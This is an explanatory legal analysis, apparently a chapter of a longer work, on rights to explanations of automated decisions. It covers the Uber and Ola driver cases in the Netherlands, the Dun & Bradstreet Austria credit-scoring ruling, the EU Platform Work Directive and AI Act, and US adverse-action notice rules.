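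Uber said that its fraud software applied dozens of rules and that two employees then reviewed the case. Internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's output before confirming fraud, but Uber offered little evidence of what they had done in these cases.

Uber's review team worked in Kraków, and the judges saw no evidence that it had contacted the first, second or fourth driver or let them respond. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the judges also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to remove him. The AI Incident Database notes that Uber had not made clear how qualified the reviewers were. The judges concluded that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

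The other parts of the test were easier. Uber had not seriously disputed that it profiled the drivers by using their data to assess their reliability and behaviour. Deactivation had a legal effect because it ended their contracts, and a significant practical effect because it ended their income from the app. Uber had therefore violated Article 22.

The third driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which he did not dispute. The judges thought the interview made human involvement plausible. Their inference is reasonable, but an interview is only indirect evidence, because an employee can listen to a driver and still do whatever the software recommends. The rate at which reviewers overrule the software would be more informative, although a low rate could also mean that the software is usually right.

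### What the companies had to explain

The judges required information about the factors behind a decision and their respective weight "at an aggregate level". It had to be complete enough for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), a commentary on the three rulings, Metikoš argues that this amounts to a right to an explanation of the individual decision. Some scholars had argued that the GDPR required only a general description of the system. (The EU's Court of Justice has since given its own reading of "meaningful information", in a case about a refused phone contract.)

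Suppose, as an invented example, that a fraud system weighs detours heavily and cancelled trips very little. A driver who knows this can go through her trips and show that roadworks caused the detours. She still cannot recalculate her score, because she does not know how many points each detour adds or what total triggers deactivation. The Houston teachers would have found this inadequate, but it is far more useful to her than being told only that the reason was "fraud".

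The orders covered much more than dismissals. According to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of “gig workers”*, both companies had to explain how they allocated work and set fares. Ola also had to explain its fraud probability scores and the earnings profiles it kept on drivers. TaxiPoint reports that the orders also covered internal profiles and tags about drivers' performance.

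The format of the data also mattered. Article 20 of the GDPR lets people transfer certain data to another organisation, and the judges did not accept PDF files as machine-readable for that purpose. A driver can read a PDF of one trip, but a union comparing thousands of trips needs something closer to a spreadsheet.

Uber argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, helping fraudsters to avoid detection and competitors to copy its methods. The judges accepted that the companies could withhold some information. But Dutch law allows a refusal only as far as it is necessary and proportionate, and withholding everything was neither, since Uber and Ola could give a partial explanation. This seems right for the drivers in these cases. A driver can't answer an accusation without knowing what Uber thinks he did, and a real fraudster presumably knows that already. The exact threshold for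 detours would help a driver commit fraud more than it would help him dispute an accusation.

### Having to prove automation first

The appeal court also read Article 15 as requiring an explanation of a decision's logic only if the decision was solely automated. This will hurt other drivers, because a driver who wants to know how the software worked must first show that no human played a meaningful part, which is very hard to do from outside the company.

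If a dismissed driver asks for the logic behind her dismissal, the company may reply that an employee made the decision. To prove otherwise, she would need to know what the employee saw, how long he spent on her case and whether he ever disagreed with the software. Only the company has this information, and it may not have to give it to her unless she can show that the decision was automated. The drivers' union complained about this burden after the 2021 rulings.

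The appeal judges eased the problem by expecting Uber to support its description of the review. The drivers had lost in 2021 because they did not contest that description, but three of them won in 2023 because Uber could not back it up. Still, a court tests the company's description only if a driver sues, and most people who lose an account on an app will not sue.

Metikoš thinks the judges read Article 15 too narrowly. Article 15 requires information about automated decision-making, including the kind covered by Article 22, and meaningful information about the logic "at least in those cases". The judges relied on the English and French versions to limit this to Article 22 decisions. Metikoš replies that "those cases" can just as well mean all the automated decision-making mentioned earlier in the sentence. Austria's data protection authority took the broader view in 2020, when it ordered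 an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated. Metikoš concedes that the Dutch judges' reading is understandable because the wording is unclear.

The broader reading makes more sense in practice because software can determine a result even if an employee has the last word, as the Wisconsin defendant Eric Loomis feared when a judge consulted his risk score. Under the narrow reading, adding a genuine human reviewer is good for drivers but also frees the company from the duty to explain its software, which is an odd incentive. The third Uber driver, for example, got an interview but lost his claim for an explanation of the software's logic.

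### Penalties for silence

Even the drivers who won had trouble getting an explanation. On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal ruling for two of them, one from the UK and one from Portugal. By then Uber owed the drivers €584,000 in penalties (€4,000 a day for 146 days), and the amount would keep rising until it complied.

ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the drivers' union, says that Uber had supplied only more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic. Uber provided nothing useful about the profiling or the factors behind the decision, and again argued that the decisions had not been automated. The judge suggested that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to protect its business model.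 According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023), Uber said that "very specific circumstances" had led it to flag the accounts and that human teams had reviewed the decisions.

Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports that the court found Uber's explanation to a third driver sufficient. Neither the union nor Silicon Republic reports that the explanation helped him get his account back. The penalties were a substantial sum for two people, but they were for withholding information, not for lost earnings. A court order to explain a dismissal also does not decide whether the driver committed fraud.

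Transport for London, which licenses the city's private-hire drivers, revoked the licence of one of the six drivers in the undefended case after Uber reported his dismissal as a matter of routine. According to ADCU's *Dutch & UK courts order Uber to reinstate ‘robo-fired’ drivers*, a London magistrates' court ordered the regulator to give the licence back. The Digital Freedom Fund, which helped pay for the drivers' litigation, says that the regulator later stopped automatically revoking licences when facial recognition or location checks suggested that a driver had shared his account.

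Employment law can offer a more direct remedy. *The Role(s) Played by Trade Unions in Strategic Litigation* (Greville and Gauci, 2026) describes an Australian case in which a union supported an Uber driver who had unfairly lost his account. The Fair Work Commission awarded him his lost pay. In the Netherlands, the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on Uber concerned whether its drivers are employees, not what data they can see. When the case returned to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in January 2026, the judges declined to treat all drivers as employees, according to Eurofound (2026), the EU agency that studies working conditions.

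### Pooling the data

It is hard to tell from one driver's file whether an algorithm pays people fairly, but thousands of files together can serve as outcome data. James Farrar, a former Uber driver, saw the value of such records when he sued over his employment status. In an interview for *Gig Workers are in the Driver's Seat in Europe*, he recalls that Uber came to the tribunal with "sheaves of paper" covering every hour he had worked. He then founded Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps drivers request their data and, if they choose, pool it.

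Uber and Ola told the Amsterdam District Court in 2021 that the drivers were abusing the right of access, because they wanted to gather evidence and strengthen their bargaining position. The court disagreed, reasoning that people don't have to give a reason for requesting their own data, so having a further purpose doesn't invalidate the request. The abuse clause in the proposed Digital Omnibus could give companies a new chance to make this argument.

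According to the Digital Freedom Fund, a 2025 study by Worker Info Exchange and the University of Oxford found that Uber's dynamic pay had reduced drivers' earnings and made them less predictable. Dynamic pay varies from trip to trip, instead of following fixed rates for time and distance. In November 2025, Worker Info Exchange's sister organisation, WIE International, formally demanded that Uber stop using dynamic pay, and on 2 September 2026 it began a collective action in Amsterdam.

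The claim covers anyone who has driven for Uber since December 2020 in the UK or six EU countries, including France and Germany. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim, argues that Uber violates Article 22 by setting pay and allocating rides without human involvement. WIE International asks the court to stop this, order Uber to destroy the data it used to train its algorithms, and award compensation.

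Oxera, an economics consultancy that WIE International hired, estimated drivers' losses from trip records that drivers had obtained through access requests. In the Dutch data, 48% of drivers earned less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the UK data, 66.7% earned less, with an average loss of £5,337. These figures are preliminary and come from one side of a lawsuit. The percentages may also be too high for drivers in general, because drivers whose pay had fallen may have been more likely to request their data. Oxera needed the drivers' records to make the estimate, but it did not need to see the pricing algorithm.

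It should also be easier to show that these decisions are automated. An employee might review a fraud case, but is very unlikely to approve each fare before the app offers a driver the trip.

### What a regulator found

French drivers sought data about the decisions affecting them with help from PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association. More than 170 of them then complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, through a human rights organisation. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

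In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), it found that Uber had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated them for low ratings, with no human involvement. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions, made between 2018 and 2022. The authority says Uber has since stopped the practice (PPC Land, 2026).

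Uber is appealing the fine. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also called the fine disproportionate, since only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

A regulator can largely avoid the circular problem that individual drivers face, because it can demand a company's internal records before anyone has proved that a decision was automated. CNIL's findings differ somewhat from the appeal court's. Its summary mentions only temporary deactivations for fraud, while the court had found that three permanent ones were solely automated. The two findings are compatible because the court was deciding whether Uber had adequately supported its account of those three cases, not how Uber's fraud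 team generally worked.

A fine does not compensate drivers or restore their accounts. PersonalData.IO says it is preparing a class action for that purpose. The claimants could use the authority's findings if those findings survive the appeal.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024, partly to regulate how apps use algorithms to manage people. Its most important change for drivers is that it covers systems that "take or support" decisions, so a company cannot avoid the rules by pointing to an employee who reviewed the software's output. A driver who wants an explanation no longer has to prove that the decision was solely automated.

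By a worker's first working day, platforms must explain which automated systems they use, what the main parameters are and how much each one matters. They must give workers' representatives more detailed information. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give the driver written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and name someone the driver can discuss it with.

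The driver can then ask for a review, and the platform normally has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it within another two weeks or, if that is impossible, compensate her. This connects an explanation to a remedy, which the Amsterdam drivers' access requests could not do. These rules also protect self-employed people, so a driver does not first have to prove that she is an employee.

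The directive also strengthens unions' access to information. Workers' representatives can consult an expert of their choice about the algorithms, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert. Courts can order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information. However, the directive does not forbid automated pay, so it would not by itself give the drivers in the 2026 pay claim what they want.

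EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Some already had related rules. Spain, for example, has required companies since 2021 to tell staff representatives how algorithms affect working conditions. A directive does not bind private companies directly, so drivers in a country that misses the deadline still have to rely on the GDPR against an app company, and they have to show that a decision was solely automated. The British drivers who brought most of the Amsterdam cases cannot use the directive at home, because the UK has left the EU.

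## A refused phone contract in Vienna and the EU right to an explanation

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. The operator had obtained the assessment from a credit bureau now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Unlike the Uber and Ola drivers, CK faced the problem that the company refusing her had not calculated the score itself.

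The bureau told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand. A Vienna court later saw clear signs that the bureau's information was wrong. Her case went to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on what companies must tell the people they score.

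### How credit bureaus came under the rules

CK's case depended on the two GDPR articles that the drivers had used. Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and to information about the decision's significance and likely consequences for her. Where a contract or her consent allows the decision, Article 22(3) lets her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

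Both provisions depend on an automated decision, and credit bureaus used to argue that they did not make one. A bureau could say it only supplied a number, leaving the phone company to claim it did not know how the bureau had calculated it. The CJEU addressed this argument on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), the court held that an automated credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

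Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, welcomed the ruling because it closed a gap in protection in cases involving three parties. She also noted that the CJEU had left open when a score stops being decisive, and how anyone could prove it. If a phone company rejects everyone who scores below 50, the score is clearly decisive. If its staff also read payslips and often accept people who score 45, the score may not be decisive, but an applicant cannot see how often that happens.

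### What the bureau has to explain

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) must give a person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result in her case, because the right is meant to help her contest the decision, and she cannot properly do so without understanding the reasons for it. The ruling largely settles the scholars' dispute over the GDPR in favour of explaining the individual decision.

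The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, so that she can understand which data it used and how. It must do this even if the calculation is complicated. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

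CK could also claim the profile that the bureau had created for the phone company, because the GDPR covers personal data that a company generates itself. If that profile differed from the favourable score she had received, the bureau had to explain the difference.

The Vienna court had wanted more. It had appointed an expert, who said that the bureau should disclose:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
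- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data would have received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the bureau had produced with the same method in the six months before and after hers. With all this, someone could recalculate her score and check whether the bureau had treated her like everyone else. In the terms used earlier, the expert asked for personal inputs, system information and outcome data.

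The CJEU did not require any such list. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to check whether it was true. The judges replied that she could check her personal data under another part of Article 15. Her data could be accurate, though, even if the bureau's account of what it did with them was false. A false account would breach the GDPR, since the bureau must explain what it "actually applied", but she might have no way to discover the breach.

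### An explanation that passes and one that fails

Suppose a bureau scores people out of 100 by adding and subtracting points, and a phone company accepts anyone who scores at least 50. With invented figures, this explanation would probably meet the CJEU's test:

> We gave you a score of 42, and the phone company requires 50. We used your date of birth, your address and one payment record. A debt collector reported in March that you had not paid a €90 electricity bill, which lowered your score by 15 points. Your address lowered it by 10, because people in your district miss payments more often than average. Your age made no difference. Your score would have been high enough without the unpaid bill (57) or with an address in a district where people miss payments at the average rate (52).

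This one would fail:

> We calculated your score with a recognised statistical method that gives equal weight to several socio-demographic factors. The exact calculation is a trade secret. Our business customers make their own decisions.

With the first explanation, the applicant can show that she paid the bill or that the debt belonged to somebody else, and she can object to losing points for her neighbours' behaviour. She still cannot tell whether the bureau has described its method truthfully. The second explanation does not identify the data or their effect, so she could only ask the company to reconsider.

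Real explanations can fall between the two. Magenta's *Erklärung über die involvierte Logik in der Bonitätsprüfung* (2026), a notice from an Austrian phone company, is quite informative about the company's credit checks in general. It says that one of the scores Magenta buys from the credit bureau CRIF uses age, sex, name and address, but not income or wealth. A customer's score can therefore change when she moves house. It can also change while her personal data stay the same, because CRIF also uses general statistics. A machine-learning model then estimates the risk of non-payment, and the cut-off depends on whether the contract includes a phone paid for in instalments.

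Magenta does not publish the cut-offs, and it describes CRIF's exact calculation as a trade secret. This is reasonable for a notice written in advance for every customer, but someone Magenta has refused would need to know which of these factors counted against her and by how much.

### Who gets to see a trade secret

Austrian law used to deny access, as a rule, if it would endanger a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because an authority or court has to weigh the competing interests in each case. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much of it the person may see.

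This is better for the applicant than having to accept the company's word that its method is secret, but weaker than what the prisoners in New York obtained when a court let their own expert examine the COMPAS models. A judge reading a scoring formula alone may miss a mistake that a statistician would see immediately. EU law already takes another approach in lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, where a court can restrict access to confidential documents but must let at least one person from each side and the parties' lawyers see them. The Vienna court asked what CK should receive if only the judge saw the secret material, and the CJEU left that to be decided case by case, by weighing the competing interests.

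The procedure also begins only if the company says it is withholding a secret. A company that sends a simple but misleading explanation and mentions no secrets has no reason to send the authority anything. The authority can demand all the information it needs for its work, but somebody usually has to complain first. Arthur Cox hopes companies can avoid having to disclose technical details by preparing a simple explanation in advance. That is sensible advice for a company, but it may leave nobody outside the company able to check the explanation.

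### More than five years after the order

CK had won in Austria before her case reached the CJEU. The data protection authority had ordered the bureau to explain the logic of its assessment, and a federal court confirmed in 2019 that the bureau had broken the law. Vienna's administrative court described in its request to the CJEU how little she had gained from this (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022).

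| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 October 2019 | The federal court gives the bureau two weeks to explain its logic or justify its refusal |
| 13 January 2020 | The City of Vienna refuses to enforce the order |
| 11 February 2022 | The Vienna court sends its questions to the CJEU |
| December 2022 to February 2024 | The CJEU suspends the case, at first to wait for the SCHUFA ruling |
| 27 February 2025 | The CJEU gives its answers |

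The city said the bureau had already explained enough, although the bureau had told CK nothing new since the order. According to the Verwaltungsgericht Wien, the city had no power to decide whether the explanation was sufficient, because its job was to enforce the federal court's order. But the order did not specify what the bureau had to hand over, so the Vienna court needed help from an expert and then from the CJEU.

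The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) points out that the CJEU does not decide the underlying dispute, so the case had to return to Vienna. It is unclear whether CK has since received a proper explanation. The CJEU ruled 64 months after the federal court's order, and the phone contract would have cost her €640 over that time. Few people would spend so long on a lawsuit over that amount. Her persistence will mainly benefit people who later ask for an explanation.

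### What authorities and courts have done since

Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the business association that represents credit bureaus to say that it should expect a high standard for explanations. A general description of the bureaus' methods would probably not be enough, and an explanation had to deal with the individual's own case. The authority also warned that it could fine companies that did not comply.

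The authority applied this standard in a case about an energy contract. In October 2023 a man applied to the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft through an agent. Within a minute, the supplier sent a message welcoming him as a customer and another rejecting him because of his credit rating from KSV1870, an Austrian credit bureau. The supplier said it received up to 10,000 applications a month and could not have people assess them all.

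The two companies' replies show how the old gap worked. According to the Datenschutzbehörde's *Datenschutzbeschwerde (Automatisierte Entscheidungen im Einzelfall einschließlich Profiling)* (2025), KSV1870 said that the supplier alone had made the decision. The supplier referred him to KSV1870's information about the score and argued that the refusal had not significantly affected him because he had found another contract, although a more expensive one.

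The authority found that KSV1870 had made an unlawful automated decision and that both companies had failed to explain it. It rejected his claim that the supplier had violated Article 22. It gave the companies four weeks to tell him which data had gone into the score, which mathematical and statistical principles had been used to calculate it, and how each item had influenced the result. It also banned KSV1870 from calculating scores about him for automated decisions without his consent. The privacy group noyb (2025), which represented him, announced the decision as a win.

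But his score had improved before any of this. He had written to KSV1870 that he would sue to correct any false or incomplete data. The bureau treated the letter as a request for correction, had someone review his score and gave him a better one. The supplier had already offered him a contract on different terms in January 2024, but by then he had signed with a competitor. Like many people in Idaho who asked for their care budgets to be reconsidered, he got a better result from human review without knowing how the formula worked, and he did not learn from the new score what had been wrong with the old one.

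Other decisions have also favoured applicants. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that an Austrian court applied the CJEU's ruling and rejected a credit agency's claim that its method was a trade secret. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes a 2025 decision by Hamburg's authority that applied the same principles to the financial sector. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that German courts in Bamberg and Bremen ruled against automated SCHUFA scores.

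Austria's highest administrative court has been stricter about who can claim an explanation. In a case decided in June 2026, a man had asked a credit bureau for information in 2021, two years after a mail-order company looked up his score. A lower court thought it was enough that a poor score could lead the retailer to refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) disagreed and set the judgment aside, because the lower court had not identified any specific decision about him or its effects. The higher court has taken this position since December 2025.

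This reading makes it hard to investigate a score before it does any damage. Someone who wants to check her score before applying for a mortgage can ask for her data, but she apparently cannot demand an explanation of the logic until a company has made a decision based on the score. Even then, she can only ask if she knows about the decision. An online shop may leave out the option to pay by invoice, and a customer who never sees it may not realise that anyone has scored her.

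The same court also sided with a credit bureau over the general economic statistics used to calculate a score. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, the judges distinguished these from the score itself, which is about an individual. If a district's rate of missed payments counts as such a statistic, the applicant in the sample explanation could learn that her address had lowered her score by 10 points but not see the figure that made her district look risky. The CJEU may give more guidance, since *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reported a new request for a ruling on automated credit checks.

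### Does an explanation help anyone win?

Metikoš had the Vienna case in mind when he called the right to an explanation a "procedural sedative". He accepts that SCHUFA closed a serious loophole, but he objects that the 2025 ruling leaves the technical material out of the explanation, so outsiders can hardly check it. He writes that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation but "not a right to an accurate explanation". He also expects companies to use the trade secret procedure to cause delay, because the authorities and judges who must do the balancing are already overworked.

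Some of the difficulty is technical. Researchers interpreting a complex model can arrive at several contradictory explanations, a problem known as the Rashomon effect. A company can then give whichever explanation suits it, perhaps without realising that there are others.

Even a simple and truthful explanation can be selective. In the invented example, either a paid bill or an average address would have brought the applicant up to 50 points. The bureau could list her address among the data it used but tell her only that a paid bill would have changed the result. She might then spend weeks looking for an old receipt when her best argument was that the bureau had penalised her for living in a poor district.

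The ruling is strong because it ties the explanation to the ability to challenge the decision. The CJEU said that the main purpose of the right is to let people "effectively" express their view and contest the result. A judge can therefore reject an explanation that is easy to read but useless for a challenge. The European consumer organisation BEUC relies on this in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), which also cites *Ligue des droits humains*, an earlier CJEU case about access to police data. In that case, the judges held that people need enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile.

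The authority's order supports BEUC's reading because it required KSV1870 to disclose the influence of each item of data. But Metikoš is right that this does not let the applicant verify what she is told. The CJEU's ruling also leaves the outcome of a challenge open. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must allow a challenge that is "real, profound and promising", and the CJEU did not require that much. Article 22(3) lets a person contest a refusal but does not specify when the company must reverse it. If the unpaid bill was genuine, even a perfect explanation would probably confirm the refusal.

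### A second right under the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

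The most useful difference from the GDPR is that Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. A driver dismissed by a manager who mostly follows the software's advice could ask for an explanation without first proving that the manager's review was a formality. The request goes to the organisation that used the system to make the decision, so an applicant can start with the company that refused her. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so CK's claim would probably remain a GDPR matter. A simple scoring formula might also fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

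BEUC wants official guidelines that encourage companies to explain decisions without being asked, and require them to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request. A consumer who suspects a violation could then complain to the authority that supervises AI systems. BEUC's hope that explanations will reveal biased data or poor testing seems optimistic, because a company can accurately describe the main elements of one decision without mentioning how its system treats other people. Metikoš hopes that courts will read Article 86 as requiring the simpler models he recommends.

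Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), the EU has since adopted amendments that delay key obligations for high-risk systems. The new date for systems on the list is 2 December 2027. The delay concerns the chapter that classifies and regulates high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and its date appears not to have changed. But the right applies only if a system is high-risk, so a company could argue that nobody can exercise it until the classification rules apply.

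### What may change in the GDPR

The proposed Digital Omnibus could affect both requests for information and automated decisions. The Commission's abuse clause, aimed at access requests made for purposes other than data protection, could easily have covered a request for evidence to use in a lawsuit.

The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from February, removed the reference to other purposes from the explanatory text. Under the draft, an organisation would have to show that the person had an abusive intention. The draft's examples include provoking a refusal to demand compensation, sending large numbers of similar requests solely to cause harm, and offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. Gathering evidence is not among them, which should reassure workers and rejected applicants. The last example could still cause trouble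 for someone negotiating a settlement, because if she offers to drop all her demands in return for a payment, she is also offering to withdraw her access request.

The Commission wanted to make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could make it. The energy supplier with 10,000 applications a month would no longer have to show that manual checks were impossible. The member states' early compromise appeared to drop this change, but in July EDRi still feared that the package could make high-stakes automated decisions easier to justify.

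According to EDRi, a group of countries led by Germany and Poland blocked the Council's compromise in late June 2026. The member states settled their position on 21 October, as the Council announced in *Digital rulebook*. The European Parliament still has to agree its own position before final negotiations can start. The Datenschutzbehörde predicted in its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) that the negotiations would take at least two to three years. Until they end, the GDPR's existing rules on access and automated decisions continue to apply, as the CJEU has interpreted them.

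## Refused credit in the United States: stated reasons, free reports and disputes

CK won a court order for an explanation in Austria and was still arguing about it more than five years later. A refused borrower in the United States should get the lender's reasons within weeks under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), and the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) lets her check and dispute the credit bureau's file on her. These rights work fairly well when the borrower's data are wrong, but they do much less when the data are right and the lender's model is bad or discriminatory.

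### What a refused borrower receives

Take the loan applicant whose debt-to-income ratio came out at 45% instead of 30% because of a loan she had already cleared, and suppose that the mistake is in the credit bureau's file. The two statutes set these time limits:

| Step | Who has to act | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notify her of the decision | Lender | 30 days from a complete application |
| Ask for the reasons, if the letter leaves them out | Borrower | 60 days from the notice |
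| Supply the reasons | Lender | 30 days from her request |
| Ask for a free credit report | Borrower | 60 days from the notice |
| Investigate a dispute | Credit bureau | Usually 30 days, at most 45 |

The second and third steps exist because a lender may either give its reasons in the letter or tell her that she has the right to ask for them. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, allows either option, and America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the passage.

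The lender's reasons must be specific. It cannot just cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score, according to the regulation as quoted on BankersOnline, a forum for bank compliance staff. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. The lender may not leave out a principal reason. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the bureau thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

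However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she has not lived at her address long enough.

If the lender used a credit report, the FCRA requires it to give the applicant more information. The lender must name the bureau and tell her that she has the right to a free report and to dispute what it contains. It must also disclose any credit score it used, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered her score, as the law firm Severson & Werson (2011) explains. The lender may list a fifth factor if one of them is the number of recent inquiries, meaning requests by companies to see her file.

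She may therefore receive two lists that do not match, because the key factors concern the bureau's score and the ECOA reasons concern the lender's decision. Credit scores generally ignore income, so "debt-to-income ratio" could be the lender's main reason without appearing among the key factors. A lender that sends only the key factors has not complied with ECOA.

### How lost points become reasons

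Lenders often store their reasons as reason codes, each of which stands for a standard phrase. The simplest way to choose the codes is to start from a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up.

The CFPB accepts two methods for picking reasons from a scorecard, as well as any other that gives substantially similar results. One compares the applicant with people who only just passed, and the other compares her with all applicants. In both cases, the lender looks for the factors on which she fell furthest below the average. In this invented example, the lender requires 150 points:

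| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 10 | 30 | 34 |
| Missed payments | 40 | 42 | 52 |
| Length of credit history | 18 | 30 | 32 |
| Recent applications for credit | 24 | 27 | 40 |
| Time at current address | 20 | 23 | 26 |
| **Total** | **112** | **152** | **184** |

Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, she scores 20 points lower on her debt ratio and 12 lower on the length of her credit history, so a lender that gives two reasons would name those. Compared with all applicants, she scores 24 points lower on her debt ratio, 16 lower on recent applications and 14 lower on the length of her credit history. The lender could therefore lawfully give either credit history or recent applications as its second reason, depending on which comparison it uses.

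Either way, the first reason is useful to her. She knows her debts take up only 30% of her income, so she has grounds to suspect a mistake and can look for it among her debts. If the scorecard gives 50 points for a ratio of 30%, her correct total is 152 and the lender should have accepted her. But she cannot work this out, because the lender does not have to send her the table.

### Why two methods can name different reasons

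A scorecard treats each factor separately, which makes the reasons for a refusal fairly easy to find. In a more complex model, one factor may matter only in combination with another, and someone has to decide how much of the refusal to attribute to each.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing these notices. The method uses Shapley values, which divide a joint result among the things that produced it. It starts from the profile of an approved applicant and replaces its values with the refused applicant's, one factor at a time, recording how much the predicted risk of default rises at each step. It does this in every possible order and averages the results for each factor.

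In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation (using a large share of one's credit limit) add 4 units of risk only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 units and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. In half of the possible orders, credit history changes before utilisation and adds nothing, and utilisation then adds all 4 units. The roles are reversed in the other half, so each gets an average of 2 units.

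A second method is to calculate how far the risk would fall if one factor improved and everything else stayed the same. Improving either credit history or utilisation would end the combination and remove all 4 units.

| Factor | Share of the blame (Shapley) | Fall in risk if only this improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

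For the same model and applicant, a letter with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries under the first method, and credit history and utilisation under the second. Suppose the lender would approve her if her risk fell by 3.5 units, and a card company has reported her utilisation wrongly. Correcting that entry would get her the loan, but the Shapley letter would give her no reason to check it because it doesn't mention utilisation.

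The second method can also fail. If the model adds 4 units when *either* of two problems is present, fixing only one changes nothing when an applicant has both, so the method attributes nothing to either. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice should guide the choice. For example, they think a refused applicant should be compared with someone close to the approval line, because she wants to know where she fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers used a more favourable profile in their illustration, although their method allows a borderline one.

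A lender therefore has some freedom to choose among reasons that sound accurate, the problem Metikoš raised about explanations in Europe. The regulation narrows the choice by requiring the lender to give the principal reasons, but it does not specify how to measure them when factors interact.

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that a lender must give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, even if its algorithm is too complicated for the lender to understand. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders against relying on the checklist in its sample forms if the real reason was not listed. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with many other guidance documents.

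The withdrawal did not change the legal duty, which comes from the statute and Regulation B. The official interpretation also remains in place, as Shanklin and colleagues note. The point about checklists, that ticking the closest available reason is not enough, is still in an appendix to the regulation, according to a copy on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations. But lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the bureau would apply the rules to machine learning, and they may be less afraid that it will.

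### What a dispute can correct

The borrower with the cleared loan has a good chance of fixing her file, even if she does not understand the scorecard. She requests the free report, finds the old loan and sends the bureau proof that she paid it off. The bureau must investigate, normally by asking the company that reported the loan, and must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify.

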